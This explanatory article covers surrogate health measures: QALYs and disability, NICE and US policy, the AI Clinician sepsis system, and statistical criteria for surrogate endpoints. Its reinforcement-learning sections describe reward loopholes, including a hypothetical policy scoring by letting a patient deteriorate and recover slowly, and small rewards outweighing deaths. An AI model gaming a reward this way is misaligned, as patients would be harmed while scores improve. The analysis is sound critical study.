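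The calculation also assumes that every month in a given state is equally good or bad, but many people disagree. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Australian adults explained how they chose between imaginary lives of different lengths. Almost half described a very poor state that they would prefer to immediate death, but only for a limited time, ranging from three months to two years. A single weight cannot represent this preference, because the early months have positive value and the later ones negative.

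### Averaging over people who disagree

An average weight can hide deep disagreement. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* cites studies in which five research groups found that people who care strongly about prolonging life give up fewer years in exchange for better health. Their high weights may reflect an attachment to life more than good health.

The invented drug could produce an average gain in QALYs even if it left half the patients worse off. Suppose half would never trade time for comfort, so they give a weight of 1 to life with or without the drug. The other half find breathlessness almost unbearable and give a weight of 0.2 without the drug and 0.6 with it. The average weights are still 0.6 and 0.8, and the average gain is still 0.08 QALYs. But each patient in the first half would lose 0.4 QALYs, while each in the second half would gain 0.56.

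Defenders of the QALY can reply that a health service decides only whether to pay for a drug, and patients remain free to refuse it. This is a good answer when the service agrees to pay. If only the patients who benefit take the invented drug, it costs about £4,300 per QALY instead of £30,000. But when the service refuses to pay because the average gain is too small, it denies the drug to people who would have benefited greatly. Where patients' values differ this much, economists should estimate the benefit for those who would choose the treatment.

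### Asking the public or asking patients

Most official QALY calculations use the public's weights, usually on the grounds that taxpayers fund the health service and any of them might become ill. But healthy people have to imagine illnesses they have never had. In the British study, 83% would trade time to avoid chronic heart failure, while half of the American patients with advanced heart failure would not trade any. The two studies used different health states and lengths of life, so the comparison is only suggestive.

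*Patient and General Population Preferences Regarding the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* compared men with advanced prostate cancer and men from the general public on the same choices. The patients' preference for an extra year of survival was about twice as strong (1.20 versus 0.59 on the study's scale). But they spent twice as long on the questionnaire (a median of 43 minutes versus 21). Hasty answers are more random and tend to make preferences look weaker, so the real difference may be smaller.

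Using patients' weights would not always help patients. Suppose the public gives life in a wheelchair a weight of 0.6, while wheelchair users give it 0.9. Switching to the users' weight would raise the estimated value of a drug that extends their lives from 0.6 to 0.9 QALYs per added year, but lower that of a treatment that restores their ability to walk from 0.4 to 0.1 QALYs per year. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received a similar warning while writing its 2024 rule on disability discrimination, and agreed not to require patients' own weights.

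### The disability paradox

In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of the people with serious, lasting disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent. They called the contrast between these answers and outsiders' expectations the disability paradox.

Length and quality of life are particularly hard to weigh when deciding whether to operate after a massive stroke. Surgeons remove part of the skull to make room for swelling, as they do after severe head injuries, and many survivors cannot walk or look after themselves without help. Neugebauer and colleagues (2014) asked more than 1,800 doctors which outcomes they would find acceptable after such a stroke, and only 38% accepted that degree of disability. Yet when Rahme and colleagues (2012) reviewed 16 studies of people who had the operation, about three-quarters of the patients or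 carers who answered were satisfied and would consent to it again.

The comparison is inexact, because some of those survivors were less disabled than the patients the doctors had in mind. Carers answered for some patients, and researchers could not ask those who had died. More than half the survivors also had symptoms of depression, and people may find it painful to tell an interviewer, or themselves, that the operation was a mistake. Still, these results are a strong reason not to assume that severely disabled survivors regret being alive.

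Outsiders may focus on what a disabled person has lost and overlook what remains. Disabled people also adapt by finding new activities and relationships, though some of the change in their quality-of-life ratings may come from lower standards, the problem of response shift. HHS adds that with practical support, people who depend on ventilators or personal care can live for many years and enjoy family, social and working lives. Disabled people can have good lives and still want treatment that would reduce their pain or improve their mobility.

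### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives?

Suppose a drug gives ten more years to two people, one in full health and the other with a disability weighted at 0.6. The QALY calculation counts 10 for the first and 6 for the second. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, an American legal organisation, argues in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that this method devalues disabled people's lives and reduces coverage of the treatments they rely on.

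Economists reply that agencies score treatments, not individual people, and that QALYs give credit for improving quality of life, which a simple count of years would ignore. The second point matters for treatments that relieve pain or restore movement. But neither point resolves the objection about life extension. If everyone who takes a drug has muscular dystrophy, scoring the drug effectively scores those patients. HHS took a similar view in 2024, saying that extra credit for improving quality of life does not excuse a lower value for extending disabled people's lives.

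The equal-value life-year is an attempt to fix this. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an independent American organisation that assesses drug prices, reports it alongside the QALY. The equal-value life-year gives every added year of life the same weight, about 0.85, roughly the average for the general population. Improvements in quality of life during years the patient would have lived anyway count the same as they do in a QALY.

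| Invented treatment | QALYs gained | Equal-value life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 4 years at a weight of 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Adds 4 years at a weight of 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Adds no time, but raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for 5 years | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The new measure removes the penalty for extending a disabled person's life, but it ignores how good the added years are. If the same patients could have either of the first two treatments, nearly everyone would prefer the second, yet the two have equal scores. Reporting both measures would show the difference, but DREDF objects to any use of the QALY, even alongside the newer measure. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, has described several other methods, including one that compares treatments on many criteria. These may avoid a particular bias, but someone still has to decide how much each benefit counts.

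### England's price for a QALY

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. In April 2026 its standard threshold for new medicines rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, the first increase since NICE began. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that NICE normally expects a medicine to cost less per QALY than the lower figure. When the cost falls between the two figures, its committees also consider factors such as how uncertain the evidence is and how innovative the medicine is.

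NICE makes exceptions to its usual threshold for some diseases. It can multiply the QALYs from treatments for the most severe diseases by up to 1.7, and its threshold for some ultra-rare diseases runs from £100,000 to £300,000. These exceptions help some disabled patients, but each year of a disabled person's life still gets a lower weight.

The increase came from a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States, according to a health minister's written answer to Parliament (Merron, 2026, *Prescription Drugs*). NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it assesses, about 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five. Supporters hope it will also encourage drug companies to invest in Britain. But money spent on those medicines can't be spent on other care. Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated that the health service gained a QALY for about every £13,000 of additional spending.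 If that contested estimate is still roughly right, buying a QALY for £30,000 would mean losing more than two elsewhere.

### Limits on QALYs in the United States

American law restricts the QALY much more. PIPC (2023), a patient advocacy coalition, points out that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare to use the QALY, or any similar measure that gives a life less value because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. The 2024 HHS rule applies more widely, to hospitals, state health programmes and others that receive federal health funding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), they may not use a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people care or give them less favourable terms.

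The rule does not ban QALYs outright. Academics can still use them, and a state health programme can use a study that calculates drug prices in several ways, as long as the programme relies only on prices from methods that do not discount life extension. Federal officials also use QALYs for other purposes. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) notes that the department's guidelines sometimes use a constant value per QALY to estimate the benefits of regulations.

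Seventeen states sued in 2024 to overturn the new disability rules, but the limit on QALYs survived. The *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) sought to strike only provisions about serving disabled people in the community instead of in institutions. The judge agreed on 23 September 2026, and the rest of the 2024 rule remains in force, according to DREDF.

Some members of Congress want a broader ban. The House of Representatives passed one along party lines in February 2024, but it did not become law. A leading Democrat called it a "Trojan horse" meant to undermine efforts to cut drug prices, according to the Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House*, which also reports the vote. The *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* would stop all federal health programmes, and state programmes with federal funding, from using prices based on QALYs.

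Banning QALYs does not remove the need to limit spending. An American insurer that refuses to cover an expensive drug has judged that the drug's benefits do not justify its price, and patients may find that judgement harder to challenge if nobody publishes the calculation. QALYs could also influence American prices indirectly. In December 2025 the Trump administration proposed two mandatory Medicare trials that would link drug rebates to prices abroad, according to Covington's *Trump Administration Announces New CMMI Models* (2025). Some foreign governments use QALYs when they negotiate those prices, so Medicare could pay less for a drug partly because of QALYs, even though it is not allowed to use them as its own threshold.

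## An AI system rewarded for keeping intensive-care patients alive

The AI Clinician, a 2018 research system for treating severe infections, received a reward when a patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty when the patient had died. Unlike a QALY, this scoring gave no weight to how well patients lived. The system was an early proof of concept, but the dispute over it shows how hard it is to choose a reward for such a system and to tell from old records whether its advice would help.

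### Learning from past patients

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions. At each step the program observes a situation (the state), chooses an action and may receive a score (the reward). It looks for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) that earns the highest total reward. A program can learn a game by trying bad moves, but experimenting this way on patients would be unethical, so a program learning to treat them has to learn from records of what doctors did.

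In sepsis, the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, looked for better doses in the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital.

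The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a state. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. They then counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, leaving out anything that had happened fewer than five times. The reward at the end of the record was 100 points if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died, with no points for anything in between. Each four-hour delay reduced the value of a reward by 1%.

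The researchers tested the resulting policy on the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They used survival to hospital discharge as the outcome because they had no 90-day data. They estimated an average score of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses similar to those the policy recommended.

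Those scores imply that deaths would have fallen by more than half. Without the discount for delay, the average score is 100 − 200 × the death rate, so 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients died, compared with the actual 16.4%. With the discount, the implied rate is lower still. Such a reduction from adjusting two existing treatments would have been extraordinary, because researchers had spent the previous decade or more failing to find new treatments that reduced deaths from sepsis.

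### Scoring a policy that nobody had followed

No patient in these records had been treated on the system's advice, so Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose doctors did what the system's policy recommends. For each decision, the method divides the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient got by the probability that doctors would choose it. It then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight. If doctors choose a treatment a quarter of the time and the policy always chooses it, the ratio is 4. If the policy would never choose it, the ratio is 0 and the patient drops out of the calculation.

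Very few patients pass this filter. If doctors and the policy have an independent 50% chance of agreeing on each decision, they agree on 13 in a row for about one patient in 8,000. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested a similar sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that only about 25 counted towards the estimate. Those 25 also had unusually short stays. Three of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote that critique. The AI Clinician paper reduced the problem by assuming that the policy would depart from its recommendation 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but those whose doctors disagreed with the policy still get very little weight.

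The method can also favour absurd policies. Gottesman and colleagues found that never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to work better than any other policy they tested, because the method counted only patients well enough to need neither. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a no-drug policy had also outscored the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's own test runs. They argued that the system could score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases, since deaths among those patients would then barely count.

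Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that if this bias had driven their results, the system would have recommended no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. That fairly answers the charge that the system had learned to avoid treatment. But a method that ranks giving no treatment above ordinary care gives little reason to believe that another policy beats ordinary care.

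The low death rate among patients whose doses matched the policy is also weak evidence for it. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared doctors' doses with a policy that chose at random and one that never treated anyone. Very sick patients get the largest doses and are the most likely to die. Most policies recommend much smaller doses, so these patients' doses tend to differ most from what almost any policy recommends.

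Researchers can use a simulator to check such estimates against a policy's true performance. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers hid simulated sepsis patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. Standard estimates made the learned policy look good, but it performed badly when the researchers ran it on the simulated patients.

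### Six survivors and a large dose

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and compared its advice with doctors' notes. One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The rebuilt system recommended restarting both at substantial doses, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs.

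The system's recommendation was based on only six past patients in the same state who had received the aggressive treatment. All six survived. Another 161 patients in that state had received very little fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of them (92%) survived. If the aggressive treatment made no difference, all six would still survive about 60% of the time.

Not all of the system's advice was this unusual. Komorowski and colleagues reported in their 2019 reply that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. But Ji and colleagues found that the 100 states with the rarest recommendations accounted for about a quarter of the training data.

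The rebuilt model also simulated recovery unrealistically. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors before they leave intensive care. Among simulated patients who survived and left, 53% were still on the drugs at the end, compared with 5% of real patients.

### Survival or laboratory values

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward. Fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within hours, but the system got no reward for correcting it. Rewarding only survival makes learning harder, because a stay may include 20 decisions but only one outcome, which doesn't show which decision mattered.

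Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. They chose 90-day survival because it "is what matters to patients". Survival is a better goal than blood pressure but only part of what matters to patients. The reward is 100 points whether a patient has gone home or is permanently unconscious on day 90.

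Many later systems combine survival with quicker rewards, which are surrogate endpoints. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which trains a language model to treat simulated sepsis patients, borrows a typical example from earlier research. It uses lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24. At each step the system earns:

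Reward = −0.025 (if SOFA is unchanged and above 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The reward adds 15 points at the end if the patient survives and subtracts 15 if the patient dies. When a change is small, tanh is close to the change itself, but it never goes above 1 or below −1. It is meant to stop one large swing in lactate from outweighing survival, but it also makes several small falls count for more than one large rise of the same total size. The table shows three patients whose SOFA score stays the same for five steps and whose lactate ends where it began.

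| Lactate over five steps | Points from lactate | Points from SOFA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Up by 4, then down by 1 four times | +4.09 | −0.13 | +3.97 |
| Down by 4, then up by 1 four times | −4.09 | −0.13 | −4.22 |

A policy that let a patient deteriorate suddenly and recover slowly would therefore earn about a quarter of the survival bonus without leaving the patient any better off. This example is hypothetical, and the system's 10-point penalty for breaking treatment guidelines might prevent some ways of producing that pattern.

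Designers can close this loophole by rewarding the plain change in lactate, so that rises and falls cancel. *medR* (2026), which automates the design of rewards for several intensive-care treatments, uses a more general version of this idea called a potential function. Even with this fix, a treatment can lower lactate without improving survival. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, found that starting vasopressors early restored blood pressure sooner and cleared lactate faster, yet two large randomised trials found no improvement in survival. A system rewarded for lower lactate could learn to score well by starting the drugs early for everyone.

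### Twenty small rewards for one death

The same problem affects one of the most prominent recent studies. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already taking norepinephrine. The study's system, OVISS, was trained on 3,608 patients in California and tested mainly on records from 227 other hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the system's (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

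The reward combined death with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and the dose of norepinephrine. According to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. The system made decisions every hour for up to 120 hours. If each reduction added a full point, 20 of them would cancel out a death.

This matters because vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine whether or not it saves lives. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large randomised trials confirmed that vasopressin reduces norepinephrine doses but found no overall reduction in deaths, though less severely ill patients may have benefited. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested a reward that weighted every component equally, but this made death count for even less. Murray and colleagues want a version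 in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death. It would be useful to test that version, and researchers could do so with the existing records.

It still would not show that the system's advice saves lives. The intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho does not test an AI system, but it may settle whether earlier vasopressin helps. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, it compares starting vasopressin when patients are on a low dose of other vasopressors with starting it when they are on a high dose, and counts deaths within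 28 days.

### Newer rewards and a bedside study

Researchers still disagree about which reward to use. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on SOFA, on the grounds that this suits a series of decisions better than a final outcome alone. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead learns its reward from clinical notes, using them to judge which patients' illnesses went better. It trained every policy with the same algorithm to isolate the effect of the reward, and compared its own with policies rewarded for survival alone or for a mixture of survival, SOFA and lactate. A reward learned from notes could capture parts of recovery that survival misses. But clinicians write the notes, so the reward may reflect their view of a good recovery more than the patient's.

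The AI Clinician has been slow to reach clinical use. In 2019 its creators called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Imperial College London later registered a study that would run the system in real time at two London hospitals and aimed to enrol 64 participants. Doctors would judge whether each suggested dose looked appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would change their prescription, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*. Their answers could reveal dangerous advice, but not whether the system helped patients live longer. The study was due to finish in June 2023. Three years later its registry status was "unknown", with no update since February 2023, according to AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*.

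### Deaths after treatment stops

Some patients in these records died after they or their families had decided against further life support. A reward for survival treats such a death as a failure, even if the patient got the care they wanted.

The AI Clinician's designers saw part of this problem. They excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life and their decisions might have distorted what the system learned. The records did not directly state whether treatment had been withdrawn, so the designers excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours.

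That rule misses people who choose comfort care later. Ji and colleagues describe a man with pneumonia and advanced lung cancer. Twelve days after his recorded period ended, he, his family and his doctors agreed that more aggressive treatment was not in his interests, and he died soon afterwards. The scoring deducted 100 points for his death, the same as for a preventable one. The rebuilt system predicted that he would survive on its doses of fluid and vasopressors, which could not have treated his cancer.

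Extending the rule to later deaths would create a different error, because removing more of the sickest patients on the basis that they died would make their treatments look safer. The London study partly avoids this problem by excluding patients who are not receiving full active care, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. That is a sensible limit for a system that aims only at survival, though patients can still change their minds after they enrol.

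Komorowski, the AI Clinician's lead author, now questions that aim. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of life for frail patients, and criticise data labels that "conflate dying with 'failure'". They still want AI to help doctors treat reversible sepsis sooner. For other patients, they suggest AI could prompt earlier conversations about what the patient wants.

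Such a system would have to distinguish patients who cannot recover from those who died because doctors stopped treating them. If it confuses the two, its predictions could lead more doctors to stop treatment, and the resulting deaths would make those predictions look correct. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but add that doctors who stopped may often have recognised correctly that a patient was dying. Nobody can tell from the records which explanation is right for a given patient, because they don't show what would have happened if treatment had continued. Komorowski and colleagues also want future systems to take account of advance directives and patients' stated preferences. Most American adults have never completed a directive, so doctors would usually still have to ask the patient or the family.

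## What the cases share and how a substitute measure can be tested

The cases so far differ in why a target improved while patients did not, and in how anyone found out.

| Target | What it stood for | How they parted | How this came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer extra heartbeats | Fewer sudden deaths | Two drugs suppressed the beats and more than doubled deaths | Placebo-controlled trial | Sales of both drugs collapsed |
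| Near-normal blood sugar | Fewer heart attacks and deaths | Fewer heart attacks but more deaths in one large trial | Trial comparing two targets | Insurers' quality measures became less strict |
| Normal haemoglobin in kidney disease | Longer life and more energy | More strokes or deaths, with little gain in energy | Three trials of higher targets | The FDA advised the lowest dose that reduces transfusions |
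| Slower tumour growth | Longer life | PI3K drugs delayed growth but caused fatal side effects | Longer follow-up of deaths | Companies withdrew most uses of the drugs |
| Survival after cardiac arrest or brain swelling | Recovery | Many of the extra survivors were severely disabled | Trials that graded disability | Little, and guidelines still recommended adrenaline |
| One-year survival after a transplant | Good care | Doctors put off telling a family about comfort care | Recordings of staff meetings | Medicare dropped its survival test for re-approval, for other reasons |
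| Low pain scores | Comfort | Dangerous sedation rose at one hospital | Study before and after a new policy | Medicare dropped its survey questions about pain |
| Feeling better with heart failure | Patient welfare | Vesnarinone helped for some months but raised deaths | Larger placebo-controlled trial | Guidelines allow related drugs for some end-stage patients |
| Being alive after 90 days, for an AI system | Patient welfare | The score counted a death after an agreed end to treatment as a failure | Review of doctors' notes | The system's lead author now wants AI to consider patients' wishes |

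### Four causes

Some treatments affect patients in ways the marker does not measure. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but also caused fatal heart rhythms, and duvelisib slowed leukaemia but made patients more vulnerable to infection.

A marker can also stop being informative when doctors raise or lower it too far. Raising a very low haemoglobin level spares patients transfusions, but raising it to normal has caused strokes. Blood sugar may be another example, though the ADVANCE trial casts doubt on this.

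Sometimes people change their behaviour to meet the target, as the transplant doctors in Newark did. A target may also omit something patients value. For example, thirty-day survival doesn't measure whether the survivor can walk, talk or recognise anyone.

These causes need different remedies. A large enough trial that counts deaths can reveal both a harmful side effect and a target set too high. It reveals much less about how a hospital will behave once its income depends on the measured result. Changing the incentive can improve that behaviour but may create a new problem, as when Medicare's fixed payment for dialysis gave clinics a reason to use too little epoetin instead of too much. Deciding what a target should include is a value judgement, which the patient should make where possible.

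Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the failures somewhat differently. They also include extreme values and people who game the measure, but they add a problem that can occur without a toxic drug or a bad incentive. Suppose a company tests ten drugs and picks the one with the best effect on a marker. That drug's result is partly due to its true benefit and partly due to luck. If the drugs' true benefits and the errors in measuring them vary by the same amount, only half of the winner's measured lead over the average drug can be expected to be real. Larger trials reduce the error, but some remains as long as the marker is an imperfect guide to the true benefit. Their model takes the goal as given, so it cannot help when people disagree about what the goal should be.

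### Why predicting the outcome is not enough

A marker can predict which patients will do badly and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment works. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and people with fewer of them are more likely to fall ill and die. Yet Ellenberg cites a large placebo-controlled trial in people without symptoms, in which the drug zidovudine changed CD4 counts but not the progress of the disease or the risk of death.

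In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a surrogate endpoint that would avoid this mistake:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate endpoint.
2. The treatment changes the clinical endpoint.
3. The surrogate endpoint predicts the clinical endpoint.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate endpoint, the treatment makes no further difference to the clinical endpoint.

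The last criterion is P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S), where Y is the clinical endpoint, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing their treatment should not change our estimate of their risk. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains the idea with three diagrams. In the ideal one, the treatment affects survival only by changing the surrogate. In another, it also affects survival directly, and in the third, its effects on the surrogate and on survival are unrelated.

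An invented example based on the heart rhythm drugs shows how the criterion works. Suppose patients with extra beats have a 5% risk of death and those without them have a 3% risk. A drug clears the extra beats in 80% of the patients who take it. If the drug affected risk only by clearing the beats, the risk among treated patients would be 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 5%, or 3.4%. But the drug also has a direct toxic effect that adds 5 percentage points to every treated patient's risk.

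| Patients | Share of group | Risk predicted from the beats | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, beats remain | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Drug, beats cleared | 80% | 3% | 8% |
| Drug, beats remain | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone on the drug | 100% | 3.4% | 8.4% |

This is a surrogate paradox. A doctor who looked only at treated patients would be reassured, because those whose extra beats had cleared died less often than the rest (8% against 10%). But the measure fails Prentice's last criterion, because among patients who still have extra beats, 10% die on the drug and only 5% on placebo.

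### Passing the criteria and still being wrong

Checking the criteria requires a trial that has already measured the clinical endpoint, and by then nobody needs a surrogate for that drug. Researchers want to use the surrogate for the next drug, which may work differently. A small trial can also miss an effect of the treatment that doesn't act through the surrogate. Laurence Freedman and colleagues therefore suggested in 1992 that researchers estimate what proportion of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains, instead of testing whether it explains all of it.

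More fundamentally, a third factor may influence both the marker and the outcome. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's criteria do not account for such common causes, so a marker can meet them without being the reason patients live longer.

In a hypothetical group of patients, half have badly damaged hearts, which give them an abnormal marker and a 10% risk of death. The other half have a normal marker and a 2% risk, so 6% die overall. A drug makes everyone's marker normal and, through an unrelated effect, also protects the damaged hearts, lowering their risk to 2%. The marker meets all four criteria, because patients with a normal marker have a 2% risk whether or not they took the drug, and nobody on the drug has an abnormal one. A second drug makes everyone's marker normal but does nothing else.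 Judging by the marker, 2% of patients on this drug should die, but 6% still do.

Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that Prentice's condition also fails if the treatment works partly through something nobody measured. They consider the condition more plausible when researchers combine several relevant markers, though it still needs a justification specific to the disease.

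*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk of a paradox. Could the treatment harm patients directly? Could a common cause explain the link between marker and outcome? Could the treatment change the marker in different people from those whose health depends on the marker?

That last possibility is easy to overlook. Suppose that each one-unit rise in a marker adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of death in older patients but has no effect on risk in younger ones. A drug is given to equal numbers of each, and it lowers the marker by 20 units in the younger patients and raises it by 5 in the older ones. The average falls by 7.5 units, which looks like a success. But the older patients' risk of death rises by one percentage point and the younger patients' risk doesn't change, so the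 overall risk rises by half a percentage point. This happens even though the drug has no hidden toxicity and the marker does affect survival in some people. Reporting the change separately by age group would reveal the problem, provided somebody suspected that age mattered.

### Comparing trials instead of patients

The most relevant evidence for whether a marker can predict a treatment's effect is how well it has predicted the effects of earlier treatments. This is a question of trial-level surrogacy, which means that treatments with larger effects on the marker have larger effects on the outcome. The older question, individual-level surrogacy, is whether patients with better markers have better outcomes. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, credit Marc Buyse and colleagues with separating the two questions in 2000.

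To measure trial-level surrogacy, researchers take the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the clinical endpoint from each trial, plot one against the other, and fit a line. In an invented example with five trials, the best-fitting line predicts 0.4 deaths prevented per 100 patients for each unit the marker falls.

| Trial | Fall in marker | Deaths prevented per 100 patients | Prediction from the line |
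|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| E | 10 | 4 | 4.0 |

R-squared is the share of the variation between trials that the line accounts for. The squared differences between the actual results and their average of 2.4 add up to 7.2, and the squared differences between them and the line add up to 0.8. R-squared is therefore 1 − 0.8/7.2, or about 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none.

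Even with such a high R-squared, predictions for a new drug are imprecise. If the drug lowers the marker by 6 units, the line predicts 2.4 deaths prevented per 100 patients, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new trial's result should usually fall, runs from 0.6 to 4.2. With a 4-unit reduction, the interval includes harm. A drug would need to lower the marker by about 4.6 units before the whole interval showed a benefit. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. It is more useful to regulators than R-squared alone because it indicates how large an improvement in the marker they should ask for. Calculations with real data must also allow for the error in each trial's own results, which usually makes the predictions less certain.

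One new drug can break the pattern. Suppose a sixth trial tests a drug that lowers the marker by 8 units but causes two extra deaths per 100 patients. R-squared would then fall from 0.89 to 0.07. The earlier trials were sound, but none of their drugs had that toxicity. Ellenberg warned in 1993 that a surrogate endpoint suited to one class of treatments may not suit a class that works differently.

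Most diseases also have too few trials to show firmly whether a substitute measure is reliable. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2026) tested whether antibody levels predict how well COVID-19 vaccines prevent symptomatic infection. It used five large vaccine trials, one of which was split to give six comparisons among people who had not been infected before. For antibodies that bind to the virus's spike protein, the correlation between the vaccines' effects on antibodies and on infection was 0.33 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to 0.83). For antibodies that block infection, adjusted for the variants in circulation, it was 0.77 (0.12 to 0.91). The corresponding R-squared values are about 0.11 and 0.59, but the intervals are so wide that the first marker might be good and the second might be poor.

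They then checked what would make the estimates more precise. When they reduced the error in each trial as if it had enrolled four times as many people, the interval for the adjusted antibodies barely narrowed (0.18 to 0.87). When they copied each trial four times, it narrowed much more (0.62 to 0.85). Many trials of different treatments are therefore more useful for this purpose than a few very large ones.

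Stijven and Gilbert also state the often unspoken assumption that the available trials are a random sample from some larger population of trials. Nobody draws trials at random, and the population is hard to define. Stijven and Gilbert accept that their conclusions might not apply to a vaccine with a different mechanism or to new variants.

### Estimating the risk in a new trial

Newer methods try to estimate how likely a surrogate paradox is when a new trial has measured only the marker. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) use data from one earlier trial that measured both the marker and the outcome. For each of the two treatment groups, they estimate a curve that gives the average outcome at every value of the marker.

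Because the curves may differ in the new trial, the method bends both at random several hundred times. Each time, it applies them to the new trial's marker values and calculates the resulting treatment effect. The "resilience probability" is the share of runs in which the treatment is harmful, so a lower value means less danger, despite the name. The method also gives a resilience bound, such as the effect that 90% of the runs exceed, and a resilience set, which contains the amounts of bending for which that bound stays above zero.

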